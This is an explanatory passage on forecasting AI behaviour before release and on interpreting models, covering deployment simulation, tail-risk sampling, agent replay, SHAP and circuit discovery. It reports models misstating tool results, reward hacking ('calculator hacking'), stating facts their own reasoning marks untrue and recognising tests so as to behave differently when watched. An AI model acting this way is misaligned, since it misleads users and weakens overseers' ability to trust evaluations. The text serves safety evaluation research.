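The logistic law and the network differ in more than model type. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic law the true future loss, which no forecaster would have, but not the early scores of the run in question. About 90% of the network's improvement over the logistic law remained when the network received only those scores and no information about loss. Another network, trained on artificial curves, received the same scores but did only about as well as the logistic law, so learning from real training runs probably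 accounts for much of the difference.

Replacing the formula with a network gives up parameters that have stated meanings. In the logistic law, a and b set the range within which the score can move, L₀ is the loss at the halfway point, and k sets how abruptly the score changes. A developer who doubts a forecast can see which of these numbers is responsible. The network's forecasts can't be traced this way, and its behaviour on unusual runs is as hard to anticipate as any other network's. Hu and colleagues hope that studying what the network has learned will suggest better formulas.

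The logistic law is clear, but its error grew about fourfold when Hu and colleagues moved from new random seeds to different model families, including a 12-billion-parameter model and one with a different architecture. The network remained more accurate than the law. It also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained an average of 77.6% of the true scores across the test runs. This average doesn't guarantee the same coverage for a new kind of model.

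A scaling law fitted to small models can help a developer decide whether to pay for a large run. The network needs scores from the first fifth of that run, so it can only help the developer decide whether to continue it.

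## How well can a trained system's behaviour be forecast before release?

Scaling laws forecast averages, such as a model's loss or its score on a test. These averages don't show whether a chatbot will answer a student's particular question correctly, or how often it will mislead or harm somebody, which a company would want to know before releasing it.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by researchers from Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, proposes using a second model to forecast only whether a system's output will be good enough by some stated measure, such as correctness or safety. The paper calls this measure *validity*. A translation program might produce any of a thousand acceptable sentences, but its users don't need to know which one it will produce if they know the translation will be accurate.

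### Forecasting success instead of output

The proposal's main example is six self-driving cars, A to F, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's depends on how foggy the weather is. Both conditions matter for C and D, while E and F show no simple pattern.

To simplify, suppose that car A completes every journey on the straightest 62.5% of routes and none on the others, while car F fails at random on 37.5% of journeys. The *Brier score* of a set of forecasts is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate says 0.625 before every journey and scores 0.234 for either car. A forecaster who also checks the route on a map can score zero for car A, but no information would improve the score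 for car F. Passengers can therefore use car A safely by avoiding winding roads, but they face the same 37.5% risk of failure on every journey in car F.

The paper defines *unpredictability* as the best score that any predictor in a given set can reach. With the Brier score, the simplest version is

min over g in G of E[(g(i, s, u) − v)²],

where i is the task, s the system, u the user, v the result, and G the set of predictors that somebody can afford to build. The answer depends on G. If G contains only logistic curves in one variable, car A is predictable and car C is not, but curves in two variables can predict both. No choice of G removes chance. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible score is 0.21.

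A car that never reaches its destination is perfectly predictable, so the proposal also requires a high success rate. The *validity envelope* is the largest set of conditions in which average success stays above one threshold and the forecaster's score stays below another. A company would run the system only under these conditions and decline requests outside them.

It can be hard to predict when a model will be right, even if its formula is simple. A classifier that labels every mole "harmless" is as simple as a model can be, but to forecast its mistakes, somebody has to work out which moles are dangerous, which is the problem the classifier was meant to solve.

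### Who makes the forecast?

The forecaster can be a person, the system itself, or an *assessor*, which is a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an early test by Burnell and colleagues, who forecast which programs would succeed at which navigation tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics competition. Using the overall success rate for every case gave a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better). Using each program's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding three facts about the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, lowered it to 0.154. Knowing which program was running therefore improved the forecasts more than adding the task facts did.

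A second early test used versions of GPT-3, an older language model, to reformat data. An assessor estimated the chance of success for each request in advance and rejected those below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy was 69.2% on the remaining requests, compared with 55.2% on all requests. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did, but the researchers had to run GPT-3 on every request to obtain it.

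These assessors learned from one kind of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) aims for forecasts that also work on new kinds. It describes each test question by how much of each general ability it requires, and each AI system by its level of each ability. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, explains that the language model GPT-4o uses 18 scoring guides to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each ability, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. A system with a low level of quantitative reasoning should fail a question that requires a lot of it, whichever test the question comes from. Zhou and colleagues report that an assessor trained on the question ratings predicts success well even on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Because each rating has a stated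 meaning, a developer can also see why the assessor predicts a failure.

Asking a model to predict its own success works less well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overconfidence was smaller in newer Claude models but showed no trend in the Llama or GPT families. The test excluded hidden step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

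*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable. Good results on some questions about a data set often did not carry over to other questions about it. On individual cases, however, models tended to be more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities. A user could therefore discard answers with middling probabilities, even though the stated probabilities were wrong.

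A model's internal activity may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of the numbers inside a network, to forecast success in mathematics and programming before the model had written anything. The forecasts helped send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The probe is a small closed-form model that forecasts the success of a large learned one, but using it requires access to the network's internal numbers.

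*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites evidence that language models fail more often on questions that people consider difficult. But people who checked the models' answers made poor use of a question's difficulty when deciding which answers to reject.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer that already has millions of users can forecast misbehaviour without an assessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses for its own models. They sample users' conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model acting as grader flags the known kinds. The forecast is the share of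 replies that the grader flags. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations and compares the share it flags with the forecast.

The forecast is therefore a sample proportion, so a statistician can calculate its sampling error without knowing anything about the network. The forecast's main assumptions are that future users will write messages like those of past users and that the replay reproduces the conditions of real use.

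Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and nine concern deceptive or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

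The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
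| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure used to train it without doing what its designers wanted. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in these ChatGPT releases. They found it when they audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have given a warning if they had run it before the real release. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

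The worst of the 20 forecasts was for the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7 per 100,000, about a sixth of the rate for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast and three times the old rate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases for forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur. If a behaviour actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15.

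### Does the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test of each model on *challenging prompts*, which are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than its predecessor did, OpenAI can expect more misbehaviour in use. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content in three successive releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

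Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so every comparison was a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. A test's inability to register a change is a real weakness, but the remaining difference is only two cases. When all 27 changes count, however small, the simulation was right on 20 and the challenging prompts on 16.

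The other alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave better forecasts than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed number of cases, so common behaviours affect the average most. The simulation gained a great deal by correctly predicting the rise in misstated tool results, and lost about as much by predicting a fall in untrue statements. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Because so few categories affect the average so much, the test could fail to detect a moderate advantage for the simulation.

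Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its estimate was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this comparison favours the simulation because it selects the categories where predicting "no change" is wrong. A developer can't make that selection before release.

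The way the forecasts were made is also a reason for caution. The team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. In the corrected analysis, the simulation's estimates for disallowed content are better than those based on challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat this as a confirmed result. The 6 March predictions, the only ones made entirely before release, didn't significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against challenging prompts).

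OpenAI tested its own method on private data, with its own models as graders. Williams and colleagues report the failed test and the corrections, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The nearest substitute for the private data is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When the team replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, so an outside auditor could use it to make a rough forecast.

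### Where the errors come from

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate),

where every rate except the actual one comes from a replay of GPT-5.4. The first factor differs from 1 if people wrote different things to the two models. The second differs from 1 if the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use.

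The replay conditions caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the conditions account for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the cause was that the replay used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be better, but this analysis covers only one release.

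Differences in what people write may matter more in future. A single model's misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they did, on average, from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions explain some of this. Recent conversations are therefore probably a better sample than old ones. OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5, and warned that the estimates reflect a particular point in time because both the traffic and OpenAI's own processing change over time.

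### When the model recognises a test

A forecast from a test assumes that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. That assumption fails if the model can tell testing from use and acts differently, a problem researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The team then searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from traditional alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

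Replayed conversations are hard to recognise as tests because real people wrote them, but some signs can still give them away. A comment beneath the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation. Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of whether a model recognises a test, since the model may do so without mentioning it.

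The problem has grown with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was being evaluated, even though it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra early, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". More tests of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from the kind of test, not the sample size.

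### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 replies on average, a developer who samples 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of seeing no cases. The developer needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about a million to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. A service that answers a million messages a day with this model would produce about 100 cases daily.

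OpenAI says in its summary that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

Such behaviour can be rare because few people write the message that triggers it, or because the model seldom gives the dangerous reply even when they do. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study the second case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with freely available weights. They compared the share of requests each model complied with when it gave its single most predictable answer with the share it complied with at least once in 10,000 sampled answers. The share rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, so a test with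 one answer per request would miss nearly all of this risk.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, and then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, q(x) its probability under the copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

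(1/k) Σ [p(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)]·h(xⱼ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one once in five. Suppose also that each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will contain about 100 harmful ones. Each is weighted by 1/2,000, so the estimated rate for the original is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the true rate. Sampling the original model directly would require about 1.25 million answers to reach the same precision.

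In practice, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The saving is smaller than in the example partly because p(x)/q(x) varies greatly between answers, so a few answers can dominate the sum. The copy must therefore misbehave often while remaining similar to the original. They make it by *activation steering*, which means averaging the network's internal numbers over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then adding a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model writes. They can also blend the two models' probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few words. An automatic search picks the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

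The method's estimates agree well with ordinary sampling where both can work. But the comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which contain on average one case of a one-in-10,000 event. It also left out requests for which none of those samples contained a harmful answer. The lowest estimates, some far below one in a million, therefore have little direct support.

Small changes in wording can affect the estimated risk of a harmful answer more than sampling error does. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% when the wording changed slightly. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor forecast of how the model will respond when thousands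 of people ask the same thing in their own words.

A forecast for many users has to combine the two kinds of rarity. If Q is the probability of harm for a randomly chosen request, the chance that at least one of n requests has a Q above a threshold τ is

1 − P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ.

If one request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated the distribution of Q from 30% of their reworded requests and correctly predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. Rewordings of the same request probably fell into both groups, which would make this task easier than forecasting behaviour after a real release.

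Importance sampling also needs the model's weights for the steering, and a reliable judge of harm. RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's replies. It generates prompts at random, keeps those that produce the most severe behaviour, searches for similar prompts that produce worse behaviour, and repeats. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. In tests for absurdly long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, RareTrap needed as few as 200 prompts.

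The probabilities apply to artificial prompts that the method builds from random numbers, and they changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts differently. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use. OpenAI's replays, by contrast, represent ordinary use but miss rare events.

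### Agents that use tools

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's Codex, for example, edits files and runs programs, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 3% of 300-step tasks would include a harmful step. But the steps are not independent, because one bad edit changes what the agent finds later. The risk for a whole task therefore can't be calculated from the risk for a single step.

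Replaying a task is also harder than replaying a conversation, because the files and websites involved may have changed. Developers can't simply let an unreleased agent act on live systems either, because it might leak data or cause damage. Williams and colleagues therefore use a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. This model has access to the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and live services that it can read but not change.

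The team tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A detector built on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the detector, so the test was fairly demanding, though a stronger model might still detect differences. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

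OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra by simulating more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's employees had set these tasks, which may differ from those that outside customers set.

Importance sampling is harder to extend to long tasks. Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the ratios p(x)/q(x) for every turn, with a simulated user writing the replies. However, they tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. If each turn were twice as likely under the altered copy as under the original, the product after ten turns would be 1/1,024. If the ratios varied between runs, the products could differ so much that a few runs would determine the whole estimate.

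People also ask for different things as agents become more capable. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. When agents first become able to run a project for a week, the stored records will contain only the shorter tasks people gave earlier models. The developer will then be forecasting outside the range of the data, as the gardener does for week 10.

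## What can be read from a coefficient, and what from a network's internals?

A developer who knows how often a chatbot will misbehave may still not know why it gave a particular answer. People usually look for such an explanation in the coefficients of a closed-form model. For a neural network, they can measure how the output responds to each input, or examine the network's internals to find the parts that produce the output.

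### A coefficient that changes sign

In a linear regression, a variable's coefficient is the difference in the expected outcome between two cases that differ by one unit in that variable and match on every other variable in the formula. It therefore depends on which other variables the analyst included.

Suppose the gardener has six plants in two beds. In the sunny bed, plants that got 0, 1 and 2 scoops of fertiliser grew to 10, 11 and 12 cm. In the shaded bed, where the gardener was more generous, plants that got 2, 3 and 4 scoops grew to 6, 7 and 8 cm. Least squares with fertiliser as the only variable gives

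height = 10.6 − 0.8 × scoops.

If the gardener adds a variable that is 1 in the shaded bed and 0 in the sunny one, the result is

height = 10 + 1 × scoops − 6 × shade,

which fits all six plants exactly. The coefficient of fertiliser has gone from −0.8 to +1.

Both calculations are correct. The first compares plants without accounting for shade, and plants given more fertiliser tend to be in shadier spots. Each extra scoop of fertiliser is associated with an average increase of 0.3 in the shade variable, so the first coefficient is 1 − 6 × 0.3, or −0.8.

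The second coefficient looks more like the effect of fertiliser, but the regression can't establish that, because the gardener may also have watered the heavily fertilised plants more. Adding variables doesn't always help. If fertiliser makes plants taller only by enlarging their leaves, a regression that includes leaf area will give fertiliser a coefficient of zero, even though withholding it would leave the plants short. The gardener can read a coefficient as a causal effect only after choosing the amounts at random or learning from other evidence which variables influence which. The teams that analysed red cards chose different control variables, so their coefficients did not all estimate the same quantity.

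Coefficients are also unstable when predictors are strongly correlated. Suppose growth equals b₁ times the litres of water given in the morning plus b₂ times the litres given in the evening. One plant gets 1 litre each time and grows 2.0 cm. Another gets 1 litre in the morning and 1.1 in the evening, and grows 2.1 cm. The coefficients must then both be 1. If the gardener misreads the second plant's growth as 2.2 cm, b₁ becomes 0 and b₂ becomes 2. If the gardener misreads it as 2.0 cm, b₁ becomes 2 and b₂ becomes 0. A 1 mm error can therefore make either the morning or the evening water seem to cause all the growth. Yet the forecast for a plant that gets 1 litre in the morning and 1.05 in the evening stays between 2.0 and 2.1 cm in all three cases.

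If two predictors have correlation r, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. That factor is about 5 when r is 0.9 and about 50 when r is 0.99. When r is 1, as for time in weeks and time in days, the factor is infinite.

These doubts are about the plants. The formula's behavior is clear, because one more scoop adds 1 cm to its output for every plant. In a network, the effect of changing one input generally depends on all the other inputs, so people can disagree about how the model itself works even when they can run it as often as they like.

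### Sharing credit among inputs

Suppose a network has learned that growth in centimetres depends on sun (s) and water (w), each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

growth = 2 + 2s + w + 6sw.

A plant grows 2 cm without sun or water, 4 cm with only sun, 3 cm with only water, and 11 cm with both. These figures fit the equation growth = 2 + 2s + w + 6sw, where s is 1 if the plant has sun and 0 if not, and w is the same for water. The term 6sw belongs to sun and water jointly, so any account of how much of the last plant's growth is due to the sun has to divide that term somehow.

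*SHAP* divides the growth due to sun and water with a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed for sharing a team's winnings. It switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input the average change it causes. Sun raises growth from 2 to 4 if it comes first, a gain of 2, and from 3 to 11 if it comes second, a gain of 8, so its Shapley value is (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Water gains 1 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its value is 4. They add up to 9, the difference in growth between a plant with both and one with neither.

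*LIME* takes a different route. It makes variations of the case in question, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. The user has to decide how quickly the weight should fall with distance, and with SHAP the user has to decide what an "absent" input looks like. Both choices change the answer:

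| Method | Credit to sun | Credit to water |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, compared with a dark, dry plant | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley, compared with a sunny, dry plant | 0 | 7 |
| Shapley, averaged over those two comparisons | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 5 | 4 |
| LIME, nearly all weight on the plant and its closest variations | 8 | 7 |

Sun matters more than water in some rows and less in others, although every row is calculated correctly for the same known function. In a real network, the number of combinations doubles with each additional input, so SHAP software also has to approximate.

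Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, cite work by Krishna and colleagues that found such disagreement between methods applied to a single model. In their own experiment, they compared explanations from the same method across different models. For each of five financial data sets, they trained 1,000 small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then measured how often two networks' explanations for the same person agreed on the five most important inputs and on whether each one helped or hurt. The methods included DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope of the output over slightly altered copies of the input.

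| Data set | Inputs | DeepSHAP, single networks | DeepSHAP, averages of four networks | SmoothGrad, single networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home loans) | 23 | 18% | 39% | 6% |
| German Credit | 70 | 11% | 27% | 1% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 63% | 75% | 29% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 29% | 54% | 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% | 60% | 57% |

A bank that retrained its network with a new seed would therefore usually give an applicant a different list of reasons. Full agreement is a strict test, though, and under DeepSHAP pairs of networks shared on average at least two-thirds of their top five features. Ley and colleagues also left out the usual measures against overfitting, and those measures could have made the networks more alike.

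The explanation method isn't necessarily at fault when explanations of two networks differ. If the networks rely on different inputs, accurate explanations of them should differ, and D'Amour and colleagues had already shown that equally accurate copies of a network can behave quite differently. Averaging several networks made the explanations more similar, but not necessarily more accurate. When Ley and colleagues instead averaged many copies of a network with random noise added to its weights, the explanations could keep becoming more similar as the noise grew and the test accuracy fell.

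### How researchers find a circuit

LIME and SHAP use only the network's inputs and output. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to find the algorithm inside it. Its most developed tool is *circuit discovery*, which looks for a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and its components read from this list and add their results to it. These components are either *attention heads*, which move information between positions, or *MLP blocks*, which process each position separately. Since each component can read what any earlier one wrote, researchers draw a connection, or *edge*, from each component to every later one. A *circuit* is a subset of these edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an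 old and much-studied language model.

The standard test case is *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To test whether an edge matters, researchers *ablate* it, replacing the signal it carries with zero, with its average over many texts, or with the signal from a corrupted text, such as one with other names. The last option, called *resampling*, requires one run on the original text, one on the corrupted text, and a third on the original with the corrupted text's signal swapped in at that edge.

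An automated method called ACDC goes through the edges one by one. If p is the full model's distribution over next words and p(C without e) is the distribution when only the edges in C other than e carry their original signals, ACDC deletes e whenever

D(p ‖ p(C without e)) < τ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ is a threshold the researcher picks. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that imitates the model less closely. Other methods estimate every edge's effect at once from gradients, or train an on–off switch for each edge.

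Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, judge a circuit on four measures. *Faithfulness* is how close the circuit's output distribution is to the full model's. *Sufficiency* is its accuracy when everything outside it is ablated, and *necessity* is how far accuracy falls when the circuit itself is ablated. *Minimality* is the share of the model's edges it uses. How closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour depends on which edges researchers leave running. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the selection method rejected. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, one set of edges scored 85 percentage points higher under that practice than when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges.

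The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the neurons' original values. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also appeared with reworded and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values barely changed between questions. The neurons supplied something close to a constant that the model relied on, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about a particular city. A researcher who only zeroed them could wrongly conclude that they hold knowledge about capitals.

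The result of any procedure that deletes edges in turn can also depend on the order in which it deletes them. Suppose two heads, P and Q, both write the right name, and the model needs only one of them. Deleting P changes almost nothing because Q is still there. Deleting Q as well would destroy the answer, so the procedure keeps Q. If it had started with Q, it would have kept P.

### How many explanations fit a small network?

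A parameter value or an explanation is *identifiable* if enough evidence would single it out. In the model y = a·b·x, for example, data can determine the product of a and b but not each weight separately. Researchers studying a trained network are in a better position because they know every weight and can run any experiment, but more than one explanation of the network may still pass their tests.

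Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to specify which steps the network carries out and which neurons carry them out.

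One strategy for explaining a network is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what each neuron in it computes. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in one tiny network and found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. They found 536 interpretations per circuit on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

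The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its steps. Suppose some neurons seem to compute "A or B" in the first algorithm above. When both inputs are 0, that step and the algorithm's output are both 0. Changing the step's value to 1, as it would be for A = 1 and B = 0, changes the output to 1. So copying those neurons' activity from a run with A = 1 and B = 0 into a run with both inputs at 0 should also change the network's output to 1. An explanation passes if the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both passed, fitting the network in a total of 159 different places.

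The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the middle layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

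These networks are far simpler than a language model, and XOR has only four input combinations on which an explanation could fail. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers, so the result shows only that if the full network has any working circuits, it has at least 3,209.

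### The same problem in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that does the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. Each gets every test sentence right when all other edges are set to zero. Each also seems necessary, since the model does no better than guessing without it, which is odd because deleting the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place. Either the few shared edges are crucial or the rest of the network interferes.

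Repeating the search gave 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One had only three edges, and Chen and colleagues could remove any of the three and still find another good circuit. They regard the circuits as meaningful, but not as *the* mechanism for the task. Even more caution is warranted, because a search that can set more than 32,000 switches may assemble a circuit that performs the task even though the whole model seldom relies on it. High accuracy doesn't rule this out.

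Ordinary circuit-discovery methods disagree about which parts of a network perform a task, even when no one is searching for disagreement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two discovery methods to six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. When the parts were heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas circuits found by a single method for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

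With that method, disabling another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as disabling its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The parts that make up these circuits are larger than single neurons and do too many jobs to explain one task. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the examples. These circuits therefore vary too much between examples to explain the task in general.

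Mahale measured what this would mean for an audit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems, and a circuit is an obvious thing to include. Mahale ran a multiverse analysis, like those psychologists run on their data, of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the type of ablation, the score and the threshold, and every option came from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends on early, middle or late layers and on few, some or many components.

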